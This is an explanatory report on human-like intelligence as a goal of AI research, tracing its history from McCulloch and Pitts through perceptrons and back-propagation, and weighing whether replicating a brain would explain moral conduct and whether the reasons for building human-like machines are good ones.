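# Human-like intelligence as a goal of AI research, and the case against merely replicating the brain

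## What would it mean to build human-like intelligence or to copy a brain?

Human-like intelligence, as a goal of artificial intelligence (AI) research, is machine intelligence that resembles people's in its behaviour, errors or inner workings. Researchers have openly pursued it since the field began in the 1950s, some by imitating the brain. Most of these borrow an idea or two from neuroscience, while a few hope one day to reproduce an entire brain in a computer. One reason they give is the hope that building something that thinks and acts as people do would teach them why people think and act that way, including why people behave morally. Critics of merely replicating the brain question what anyone would learn from a copy, even if it worked.

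Writers on the subject often use "human-level", "human-like" and "general" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things, and the differences matter for the rest of this report.

### Human-level and human-like

A machine has human-level intelligence if it performs as well as people across a stated range of tasks, however it does so. Human-like intelligence resembles that of people, whatever its level of performance. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes the difference as thinking as well as humans do versus thinking the way they do.

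A machine can be human-level at a task without being human-like. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built one from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, to play tic-tac-toe. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) describes it with some affection as a "monstrously ungainly engine". It follows a standard procedure that cannot lose, so it plays tic-tac-toe at least as well as any person. But it never slips up as a bored or hurried player might, and nothing in its construction resembles a brain.

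Spaun, a computer model from 2012, is the reverse case. It has about 2.5 million simulated neurons, arranged to resemble parts of the human brain such as the visual and motor cortices. It takes in typed or handwritten characters and responds by moving a mechanical arm. It can do eight tasks, including copying a drawing and counting. Spaun works internally much more like a person than the Tinkertoy machine does, but it is nowhere near human level across the range of things people do.

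A system can also resemble humans in its behaviour, which psychologists can measure. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a human-like system as one that gives the same spread of answers as a human population, with similar doubts and mistakes. They took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks, which have one official answer per question, and put them to a pool of 117 online participants. Participants rated each possible answer on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated their own confidence. On average, they agreed with the official answer in 69.7% of trials. Agreement was 72% on whether an act was morally permissible, but only 45% on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive",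 but participants gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness.

A program that matched every label on such a test would score 100%, which would make it unlike people. The study is small, with 2,685 trials over 270 questions, or about ten answers per question. That is enough to cast doubt on the labels, but it is little data for estimating how opinions vary on any one of them.

Ying and colleagues think resemblance to humans matters most in practice for questions that have no standard of correctness. They do not suggest that a theorem prover should reproduce human mistakes. They count moral permissibility among the questions without such a standard, though many philosophers would dispute that.

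### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can solve problems across most domains. The term concerns breadth, so a pocket calculator does not qualify even though it is better than people at arithmetic.

Researchers don't agree on how broad a machine's abilities must be to count as general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and scores machines from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test psychologists give people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence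 into ten cognitive faculties and propose assessing machines on them relative to human abilities. All of these proposals use people as the standard of comparison, but none requires a machine to function the way people do.

Some writers object to using human intelligence as the standard for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a fixed reference point, since people differ in culture, schooling and available tools, and that nobody has settled which tasks to count. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), human ability is not general, so a definition modelled on it is not general either. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal general intelligence as one that could solve any problem it recognises as a problem, within the limits of its resources and of what is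 computable. Humans fall short of this ideal, since they recognise the problem of living together in peace but have not solved it. If these critics are right, a machine could reach human level and still fall short of AGI.

Forecasts for human-like intelligence vary widely with the definition used. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that gap reflects the time it takes to put a technology to work.

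Some people think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it has in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they conclude that current large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text, amount to AGI by reasonable standards. Their title refers to human-level intelligence and their conclusion to AGI, and writers often switch between terms in this way. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

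Even if they are all correct, that doesn't settle how closely such a machine would resemble a person. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues themselves hold that intelligence need not follow the human model and that the brain is only one possible architecture for it.

### Marr's three levels

The phrase "inner workings" is ambiguous because there are several quite different ways to describe how a single device works. Marr distinguished three levels of description and explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

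The computational level concerns what a device does and why that is appropriate. A cash register, for example, adds prices rather than multiplying them, and Marr explains why using rules that any shopper would accept. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with a loaf costs the same as buying the loaf. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. If you return an item for a refund, you have spent nothing on it. Marr argues that these rules lead to addition. Multiplication breaks the first rule, since zero times the price of a loaf is zero.

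The algorithmic level concerns the procedure the device follows and how it represents the things it works on. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. You can tell at a glance whether a number is a power of ten if it is written in Arabic numerals, and whether it is a power of two if it is written in binary. Notation also affects which procedures are practical. A register can add Arabic numerals by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying, but this is very awkward with Roman numerals.

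The last level is the implementational level, which concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child who adds from right to left on paper may be following the same procedure as the cash register, but with neurons and a pencil instead of wires and transistors. The tic-tac-toe machine is another example, since it carries out its procedure with wooden parts.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so that knowing the answer at one leaves a wide choice at the others, but he did not think they were independent. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while the digital computers of his day had about as many connections as gates, the basic switching elements. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit a brain better than they suited those computers. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) likewise hold that studying neural details shows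 how those details constrain the functions and procedures at the levels above.

Marr's levels make "human-like" more precise. Ying and colleagues observe that a machine could be human-like at any one of the levels without being so at the others. The child and the cash register can be alike in what they compute and how they compute it, yet have no physical parts in common.

### Four ways of using the brain as a model

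Engineers who say that they are taking the brain as a model may mean very different projects, and each project calls for different knowledge.

The most modest approach is brain-inspired AI, which borrows selected ideas from neuroscience without copying any particular brain. The standard example is the artificial neural network, a web of simple units that pass signals to one another through adjustable connections. Dietrich and colleagues point out that when AI researchers turned to such networks in the 1980s, they drew on a simplified picture of the neuron from 1943, not on the cognitive neuroscience of their own decade. The usual way to train a network is back-propagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to correct each connection. There is still no convincing evidence that brains do this, although Dietrich and colleagues mention work suggesting that some more brain-like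 schemes may approximate it. This isn't a problem for engineers, because a borrowed idea can be useful even if brains don't work that way.

Modelling a circuit is more demanding, because the model has to be true of an actual piece of tissue. The builder needs to know which kinds of cell the tissue contains, how they connect and what signals they send, and needs recordings to check the model against. Even a sensible method may not be the one the tissue uses. In 1974 Marr proposed how neurons in the retina might recover the shade of surfaces. Under steady lighting, brightness tends to change gradually across a scene but sharply at the edges of objects and surfaces, so a system can recover the shades by filtering out the gradual changes. By the time he wrote his book, Marr no longer believed that this was a correct analysis of the retina at all.

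A third project is to reverse-engineer a function, which means working out what some part of the mind computes and by what procedure, then building a machine that does the same. The builder needs a theory at Marr's computational level and evidence about the procedure, but can mostly ignore brain tissue. Marr and Tomaso Poggio did this for stereo vision, in which the brain matches the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Their first procedure, published in 1976, solved the problem. But different procedures fail in different ways at their limits, and experiments on people's perception persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain was not using theirs. The same kind of evidence favoured their second procedure, from 1979, which kept their account of what the visual system computes.

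Whole brain emulation, the most ambitious of the four, is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. It would need a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It would also need data on how each kind of part responds to its inputs, what state the parts started in, and what signals the body was sending. The builder would need an enormous amount of data but, on the face of it, very little theory. Similarly, someone could make a working cash register by copying another one part for part, without knowing what addition is.

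Dietrich and colleagues doubt that anyone could reproduce a mind without understanding it. They concede that people can build a fire without knowing chemistry, but not without knowing that sticks burn and rocks do not. Similarly, anyone emulating a brain would have to know at least which of its physical details affect what it does. Supporters and critics of emulation disagree about how much more they would need to know.

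### The returned wallet

A woman finds a wallet on an empty railway platform. It contains some cash and a card with an address. Nobody has seen her pick up the wallet. She walks to the address and gives it back.

Now suppose that engineers have made an exact copy of her brain as it was just before she noticed the wallet, and have given the copy a suitable body, with eyes, legs and the signals a brain normally receives from the gut and bloodstream. They put it on the same platform with the same wallet, and it too walks to the address and gives the wallet back. No one can do this today, but assuming complete success leaves only the question of what anyone would learn from it.

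The example of the woman on the platform concerns moral conduct, which is what a person does when right and wrong are at stake. Moral judgement is what a person says or thinks is right or wrong. The two can differ, since plenty of people would tell an interviewer that keeping the wallet is wrong and then keep it. The benchmark questions that Ying and colleagues studied are about judgement rather than conduct.

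Someone who asks why the woman returned the wallet may be asking about the mechanism, the processes that produced the act. Perhaps she pictured the owner going through his pockets, feared a hidden camera, or had handed in so many lost things over the years that she hardly thought about it. These are rival explanations of the same act, and choosing between them is a task for psychology and neuroscience.

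One could instead ask how she, or people in general, came to be disposed to return lost property. Natural selection, parents, religion and the law may have contributed. The answer differs sharply for the woman and her copy, because she learned about other people's belongings as a child, while the copy got its memories of that childhood from the engineers.

Or one could be asking for a justification, the reasons that make returning the wallet right. Someone might say that the wallet belongs to its owner, or that losing it would hurt him more than the cash would help the finder. The justification can stay the same when the mechanism changes. If the woman had gone to the address only in the hope of a reward, quite different things would have been going on in her head, but most people would still say that returning the wallet was right.

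At the computational level, Marr asks a "why" question that is easy to confuse with justification. He asks why a computation suits a task, such as why addition suits totalling a bill. A scientist could likewise fully explain why a pickpocket's technique suits emptying pockets without showing that anyone ought to pick pockets.

The thesis is that replication alone answers none of these three questions. Replication here means making something that has the structure or behaviour of the original, whether or not anyone understands why it works. The engineers have replicated the woman once their copy returns the wallet, even if they don't know what any of its circuits are for.

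The word "alone" limits the thesis to the claim that copying a brain would not be enough to understand moral conduct. The thesis allows that engineers could learn something by experimenting on the copy. They could test hypotheses by switching off one region to see whether the wallet was still returned, or by running the same morning a thousand times with a little more cash in the wallet each time. The thesis also allows that facts about the brain, combined with a premise about what matters, could help show that an act was right. An argument for this thesis would not establish the much bolder claim that copying a brain could contribute nothing to understanding moral conduct. A supporter of brain copying may fairly ask, however, whether anyone ever meant to build a copy without experimenting on it.

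## Why did AI research set out to imitate the brain and mind?

The founders of AI generally hoped to understand what they were imitating, but they disagreed about what to imitate. Some chose the nerve cell, while others chose the steps a person takes to solve a problem. Today's large AI companies measure their machines against people but mostly don't try to make them work the way people do.

### Neurons as logic

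The idea of imitating nerve cells is older than the general-purpose electronic computer. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts worked out what a network of neurons could do if each neuron were just a switch. Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call the paper a landmark of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

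A neuron either fires or it doesn't, just as a statement is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts therefore treated each firing as a statement that whatever normally sets off that neuron has happened. In modern notation, their neuron fires if no inhibitory connection was active one step earlier and

n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … ≥ θ

Here x₁ is 1 if the first input neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, and n₁ is the number of excitatory connections from that neuron. The threshold, θ, is the number of connections that must be active at once.

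Suppose neurons A and B each have one excitatory connection to a third neuron, whose threshold is 2. Each adds 1 to the third neuron's total when it fires, so the third neuron fires only when both do, which means it computes "A and B". With a threshold of 1, it would compute "A or B". An inhibitory connection supplies "not", because in this theory even one active inhibitory connection stops the neuron from firing.

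McCulloch and Pitts used these pieces to explain an illusion. Something cold that touches your skin for a moment feels hot, but if it stays there it feels cold. In their net, a "heat" neuron fires if the skin's cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. A "cold" neuron fires if the receptor was active on both of the last two steps. Suppose the touch lasts for step 1 only. The heat neuron then fires at step 4, and the cold neuron never fires. If the touch continues, the cold neuron fires from step 3 onwards and the heat neuron stays silent. (The same rules also give a flash of heat just after a long touch ends.)

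McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model neuron left out a great deal. Its threshold and wiring are fixed, whereas a real neuron becomes harder to excite just after firing, and learning permanently changes its connections. Real neurons also don't fire in step with a shared clock, as the model's do. McCulloch and Pitts argued that for any net that changes, one could design a fictitious net of unchanging neurons that behaves the same way, but they said that neither of them considered this equivalence "a factual explanation" of learning.

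They also showed that an unlimited number of differently wired nets can compute the same function, so knowing what a net does is not enough to work out how it is wired. Piccinini (2004) calls it a common misconception that the paper proved neural nets could compute anything computable by a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory.

In a November 1946 letter to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the mathematician John von Neumann worried that by starting with the human brain they had picked about the most complicated object in existence. Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had shown that for any behaviour people could describe exactly, some mechanism could carry it out. Von Neumann thought this made matters worse, because it meant that observing what a brain does could not reveal the mechanism inside. Only microscopic work on cells could do that, and the tools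 were far too crude. He compared using them on a brain to investigating the ENIAC, a room-sized early computer, with a fire hose or by dropping cobblestones into its circuits. He suggested starting with something much simpler, such as a virus.

He continued to compare brains with machines. In a later lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he repeated that people understand organisms much less well than artificial automata, but he thought they could learn something about each from the other. His argument in the letter doesn't count against copying a brain cell by cell.

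### Turing's child and the Dartmouth conjecture

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, Alan Turing considered building a complete imitation of a person, with artificial senses and limbs. As Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), Turing reasoned that the brain might be too big to fit inside the body and would have to operate it remotely. He concluded that researchers should begin with tasks that need hardly any eyes or hands, such as games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics.

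The same report describes "unorganised machines", networks of simple neuron-like elements connected largely at random. Turing thought that an infant's cortex was such a machine, more or less, and that training could organise it. He was probably the first to consider building a computer this way, but the report was not published until long after his death.

Two years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed imitating people's conversation instead. In his imitation game, now called the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. (Brooks reverses this, giving the machine a 70% chance of fooling someone.) Johnson reports that in a 2025 test, people took the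 language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. Researchers have long disputed whether passing such a test shows intelligence.

Turing also suggested a way to build a machine that could play the game. He would program a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Such a machine would get its dispositions from its upbringing, as the woman who returned the wallet did. But the plan depends on a child's brain having little mechanism to begin with, which Turing presented only as a hope.

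The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal dated 31 August 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote the proposal and asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten researchers. The project would rest on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

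This plan was to describe intelligence first and simulate it second, so if it had worked, researchers would have had an account of how learning happens before they had a machine that learned. That is quite different from duplicating a brain in the hope of understanding the duplicate. The conjecture also concerns features of intelligence one at a time, so researchers can work on language or chess without a theory of intelligence as a whole.

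Brooks points out that the proposal doesn't describe human intelligence or argue that machines could have it. The proposal's topics include language, creativity, self-improvement and getting "neuron nets" to form concepts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later submitted four more pages, which added chess and theorem proving. So from the beginning, the project included both people who wanted to imitate neurons and people who wanted to imitate reasoning.

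### Imitating thought

Newell and Simon chose to imitate reasoning. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't take that action yet, making the action possible becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a father who needs to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which his car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery, so he now has to find a garage.

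Newell and Simon wanted GPS to solve problems by the same steps as a person, so they needed evidence about those steps. They asked students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic, which involved turning one string of symbols into another using a fixed list of rules. They then compared a transcript with the record of GPS's steps on the same problem. In their 1961 report, *GPS, a program that simulates human thought*, one student's remarks follow the program's choices quite closely for long stretches, but differ in places. At one point the student looked back and decided that he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression, and GPS had no way to reconsider an earlier step like that.

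This comparison is much more demanding than the Turing test, because a program could find every solution and still fail it. In Marr's terms, Newell and Simon were making a claim about the algorithmic level, not about neurons. But their evidence is limited, because people can't put everything they do into words, talking may change how they think, and a close match with one student on one problem doesn't show much about people in general.

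Dietrich and colleagues connect AI researchers' early confidence with behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies behaviour alone and was most influential after the Second World War. If behaviour is all that matters, a program that proves theorems might seem to have everything a thinker has. Behaviourism explains the appeal of the Turing test better than it explains GPS, since Newell and Simon cared about how a program reached its answers.

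### Imitating neurons

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, announced the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that learned to sort patterns. He built a hardware version, the Mark I, with a grid of 400 light sensors and electric motors that turned dials to adjust the strengths of its connections. Rosenblatt considered the perceptron primarily a model of the brain and secondarily a useful device, though he did not claim that it copied any actual nervous system in detail.

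In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With two inputs, its output y is 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. The number b, called the bias, does the work of the threshold in McCulloch and Pitts's neuron. After each example, the trainer supplies the correct answer t, and the machine adds (t − y)x₁ to w₁, (t − y)x₂ to w₂, and (t − y) to b. A correct answer changes nothing. If the machine outputs 0 when it should have output 1, the weights on its active inputs go up by one, and after the opposite mistake they go down by one.

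A perceptron can learn "or" starting with w₁, w₂ and b all at zero. You show it the four possible inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), repeatedly. After four corrections, w₁ and w₂ are both 1, b is 0, and it makes no more mistakes. It learns this without being given a definition of "or". Rosenblatt and others proved that if any set of weights gives the right answer for every input, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

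For some tasks, no set of weights does the job. The simplest is exclusive-or, or "one or the other but not both".

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, subtracting one b cannot make the total smaller. So w₁ + w₂ + b must also be greater than zero, which contradicts the last row.

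Two layers solve the problem. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third fires if the first is active and the second is not. McCulloch and Pitts's nets could already do this in 1943, but a person had to design the wiring. Rosenblatt's rule could train only one layer of weights, because it needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts, and nobody knows in advance what a middle unit's correct answer is.

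### How the perceptron dispute closed and reopened

Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed these limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They covered much more than exclusive-or, proving, for instance, that if each unit takes input from only a limited number of points in an image, a perceptron can't in general detect whether a figure is in one piece. According to the usual story, the book proved that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers and funders left the field.

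Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), and he rejects much of that story. Rosenblatt and his colleagues already knew that single-layer networks had serious limits and were looking for ways to train several layers. Minsky and Papert's theorems did not rule that out. Minsky and Papert offered only a judgement that extending the networks to more layers would probably prove sterile. Olazaran argues that the dispute closed because others came to treat that judgement as part of the proof.

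Olazaran attributes this to circumstances as well as to the mathematics. Newell, Simon, Minsky and others were establishing symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as strings of symbols and manipulates them by rules. They had well-equipped laboratories, generous support from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, and digital computers that suited their methods. The network researchers could not demonstrate a way to train networks with several layers, though some continued quietly in psychology, neuroscience and engineering. Olazaran's explanation is persuasive, but the lack of a training method was a real technical failure, and it's hard to tell from interviews decades later how much each factor counted.

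The dispute reopened in the 1980s, when computers had become much faster and many people were disappointed with symbolic AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, which others had discovered earlier in various forms, could train the middle layers. The method calculates how much a slight change in each weight would change the final error. This doesn't work with an all-or-none unit, because a slight change usually has no effect on the output and occasionally flips it completely. They therefore used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, giving up the all-or-none behavior of neurons that McCulloch and Pitts had started from.

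Olazaran observes that the usual story, in which a proof had ended network research, now suited the network researchers too. It let them credit the training of several layers with reviving their field. Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition of their book that the larger difficulties remained.

The same year, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that proposed such networks as an account of the human mind. In one study, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of 420 English verbs. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed" for a while, then "came" again. The network also got irregular verbs right before it began to make this sort of mistake, although nobody had given it a rule about adding "-ed".

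Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that the researchers had taught the network ten common verbs, mostly irregular, before suddenly adding the other 410. They argued that this switch had caused the childlike mistakes, and that nothing like it happens to children. If they were right, the network made mistakes like a child's, but for a different reason.

Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that the networks weren't much like brains. He knew the field, having co-written a chapter on the cerebral cortex for *Parallel Distributed Processing*. He argued that back-propagation would require signals to travel rapidly backwards along the fibres that carry a neuron's output. The units in the models could also excite some of their neighbours and inhibit others, whereas a neuron in the cortex generally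 does one or the other. Crick had no objection to building useful machines, but he regarded that as engineering. He thought that understanding how the brain works requires looking inside it, and that too few modellers were doing so.

### From imitating people to AGI

In 1976, Newell and Simon described AI as research that sought to understand human intelligence by replicating it. Thirty years later, as Dietrich and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson said the goal was to build machines that could do every job people are paid to do. A machine could meet Nilsson's goal without thinking like a person.

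The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do industrial or military work in place of a person. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* presents the term as a counterpoint to expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules and dominated AI research at the time. For some years AGI was the name of a small movement with its own journal and conference. Brooks complained in 2018 that the press had mistaken AGI for a new push towards human-level machines, when thousands of researchers had been working towards them for 62 years.

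By then, companies with far more money were using the term. OpenAI's founders wrote of "human-level AI" when they announced the organisation in 2015. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The goal survived a long series of disappointments, partly because it attracted funding. The US Navy paid for much of Rosenblatt's work, and in 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected his machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence one day. Researchers could also lose funding because of such promises. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the nervous system, but he was scathing about the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots. British support for AI fell sharply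 afterwards.

These slumps, or "AI winters", made researchers careful about what they said. Even many machine-learning researchers used to avoid the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society (AAAI, 2025).

Brooks thinks the aim of matching human intelligence nevertheless attracted most researchers into AI during its first sixty years. For decades many of them wrote programs that reasoned about toy wooden blocks. He says they did this because it was a part of the larger problem they could make progress on, and not because anyone was interested in blocks. Brooks was there and knew these people, but this is his impression of their motives, not a survey finding.

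The goal also lasted because researchers could blame each failure on the method. Dietrich and colleagues describe how disappointment with grand symbolic projects led to neural networks, to robots that learn through their bodies, and later to deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. The goal was vague enough to survive each change of method. A program that can't hold a conversation has obviously failed to match people, but nobody had agreed what would count as success. This vagueness matters more now because, as Mitchell (2024) observes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, governments and the biggest technology companies are making important decisions based on what they expect AGI to be.

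### Where researchers and companies stand

Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 researchers convened by AAAI prepared a report on the future of the field and surveyed its members. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

The best-known question was how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". TechSpot describes this as 76% of the 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and embodiment, so the number who answered about AGI may be well below 475. They also answered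 before the models of the past eighteen months existed. Someone could also doubt that scaling is enough but expect AGI to arrive soon by some other route.

Most respondents wanted to keep people as a standard for research, but not to make AGI the top priority. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 47% considered a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 41.6% valuable. But *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, reports that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. These answers are compatible, since a researcher can think that machines should reason as well as people without wanting one machine that does everything.

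The old argument over Newell and Simon's approach and Rosenblatt's also continues. When asked how much of the technique needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, 61.8% of respondents said at least half, and the other 38.2% said a quarter or less. Among those who answered on embodiment, 80% thought it helpful to learn from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Many also worried about how public attention affected their work, and the technology site Mezha reported that 74% said hype was driving research. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the panel, said in the company magazine article *Beyond big models* that if AGI implies replacing human intelligence, she would rather AI augmented it.

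The companies are more ambitious, and several now describe their goal with terms other than AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

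Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects human likeness as a goal and argued in August 2025 that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who trained as a neuroscientist, is closer to the founders' view. He would call a machine AGI only if it had all human cognitive abilities, because the human mind is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible.

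## Are the reasons for building a human-like machine good ones?

The human mind proves that general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't prove that anyone should build more of it. Dietrich and colleagues list four reasons people have had for trying to build human-like machines: company, curiosity, scientific understanding and useful labour. They reject all four, mainly because they think a machine with human-like intelligence would also need something like a human psychology, and might therefore suffer. Other critics object that such machines would weaken the position of workers, or that human intelligence varies too much to serve as a target.

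### Company and curiosity

Some people hope that humanity would no longer be alone in the universe if it created an equal. This hope need not be vanity, because people have only ever compared their observations with other humans', and an equal with a different history might notice things about them that they can't. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that this hope has quietly influenced AI since Turing, though they find the influence of the other three reasons better documented.

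They object that the hope is entirely about us and does nothing for the new being, which may end up as an exhibit, a pet or a slave. A defender could reply that people have children for selfish reasons too, and that we judge parents mostly by how they treat the child. That's fair, but it only defends builders who intend to behave like parents. Someone who can edit a friend's wishes or switch the friend off at will doesn't have an equal. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) suspects that people who want robot peers may really want something cleverer than themselves that they can still boss around. She grants that isolated elderly people are healthier with a non-human companion, particularly a dog, but a dog doesn't have to be their equal to help them.

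Curiosity is a simpler motive. When someone asked George Mallory in 1923 why he wanted to climb Everest, he answered, "Because it is there." Plenty of good science began as a private obsession, and building a mind is about the largest challenge there is. Dietrich and colleagues reply that a climber risks his own life, whereas the builder of a human-like machine puts the machine at risk. They compare building one out of curiosity to having a baby or getting a dog out of boredom.

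This objection applies only if things can go badly for the machine. Hillis and Silverman didn't wrong their Tinkertoy machine by building it for fun. Researchers motivated by curiosity could make a lot of progress before the objection began to apply, but they have no agreed test for when it does.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gives a more mundane reason why researchers keep choosing to copy people. A professor has to find graduate students projects that are new, useful and achievable. If people can already do a task, the professor knows that it is possible and that somebody wants it done.

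### Understanding and labour

The scientific reason is that building a machine as intelligent as people would show how human intelligence works. A written explanation of thinking can sound convincing even if it leaves out a step, but a program with a missing step won't run. Dietrich and colleagues disagree, writing that "Emulation is not explanation". They think nobody could replicate something so complicated without first knowing how it works, so the explanation would have to come before the machine.

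That objection applies to learning from a finished copy. Researchers can also learn from unfinished ones, as Newell and Simon did when a student reconsidered an earlier step and GPS couldn't. Dietrich and colleagues come close to accepting this for developmental robotics, in which engineers build humanoid robots, such as iCub, that learn in stages as children do. But they point out that the field's theories come mostly from earlier work with humans and other animals, and that iCub is an experimental platform, not an artificial child.

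The fourth reason is that machines could do work that is too dangerous, expensive or unpleasant for people. Brynjolfsson strengthens this argument by pointing out that specialised machines tend to fail when something unusual happens, while human-like intelligence does well. A robot that searches collapsed buildings, for example, has to cope with whatever it finds there. Dietrich and colleagues answer that an artificial human-like worker would be a slave. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for servitude, by way of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*

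An employer could reply that he only wants the work done and doesn't care whether the worker has an inner life. Dietrich and colleagues themselves say that applied AI succeeds by taking over necessary tasks that people do badly. They expect it to replace human drivers eventually, because people get distracted and ignore the rules of the road. The need for labour is therefore a reason to want machines that do particular jobs as well as people do. It is a reason to want human-like machines only if coping with the unexpected requires human-likeness, which nobody has shown.

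### Machines that have to deal with people

Ying and colleagues argue that human likeness is itself useful in practice. People work together by predicting what others will do. If a machine reasons and acts in familiar ways, its human partner can predict it more easily and spend less effort working out odd behaviour. A human-like machine could also stand in for people. Researchers have tried language models as trial customers for new products and as substitutes for human subjects in software-engineering studies. A stand-in that always gave the best answer would be useless here, because researchers want to know what people would say, including their mistakes.

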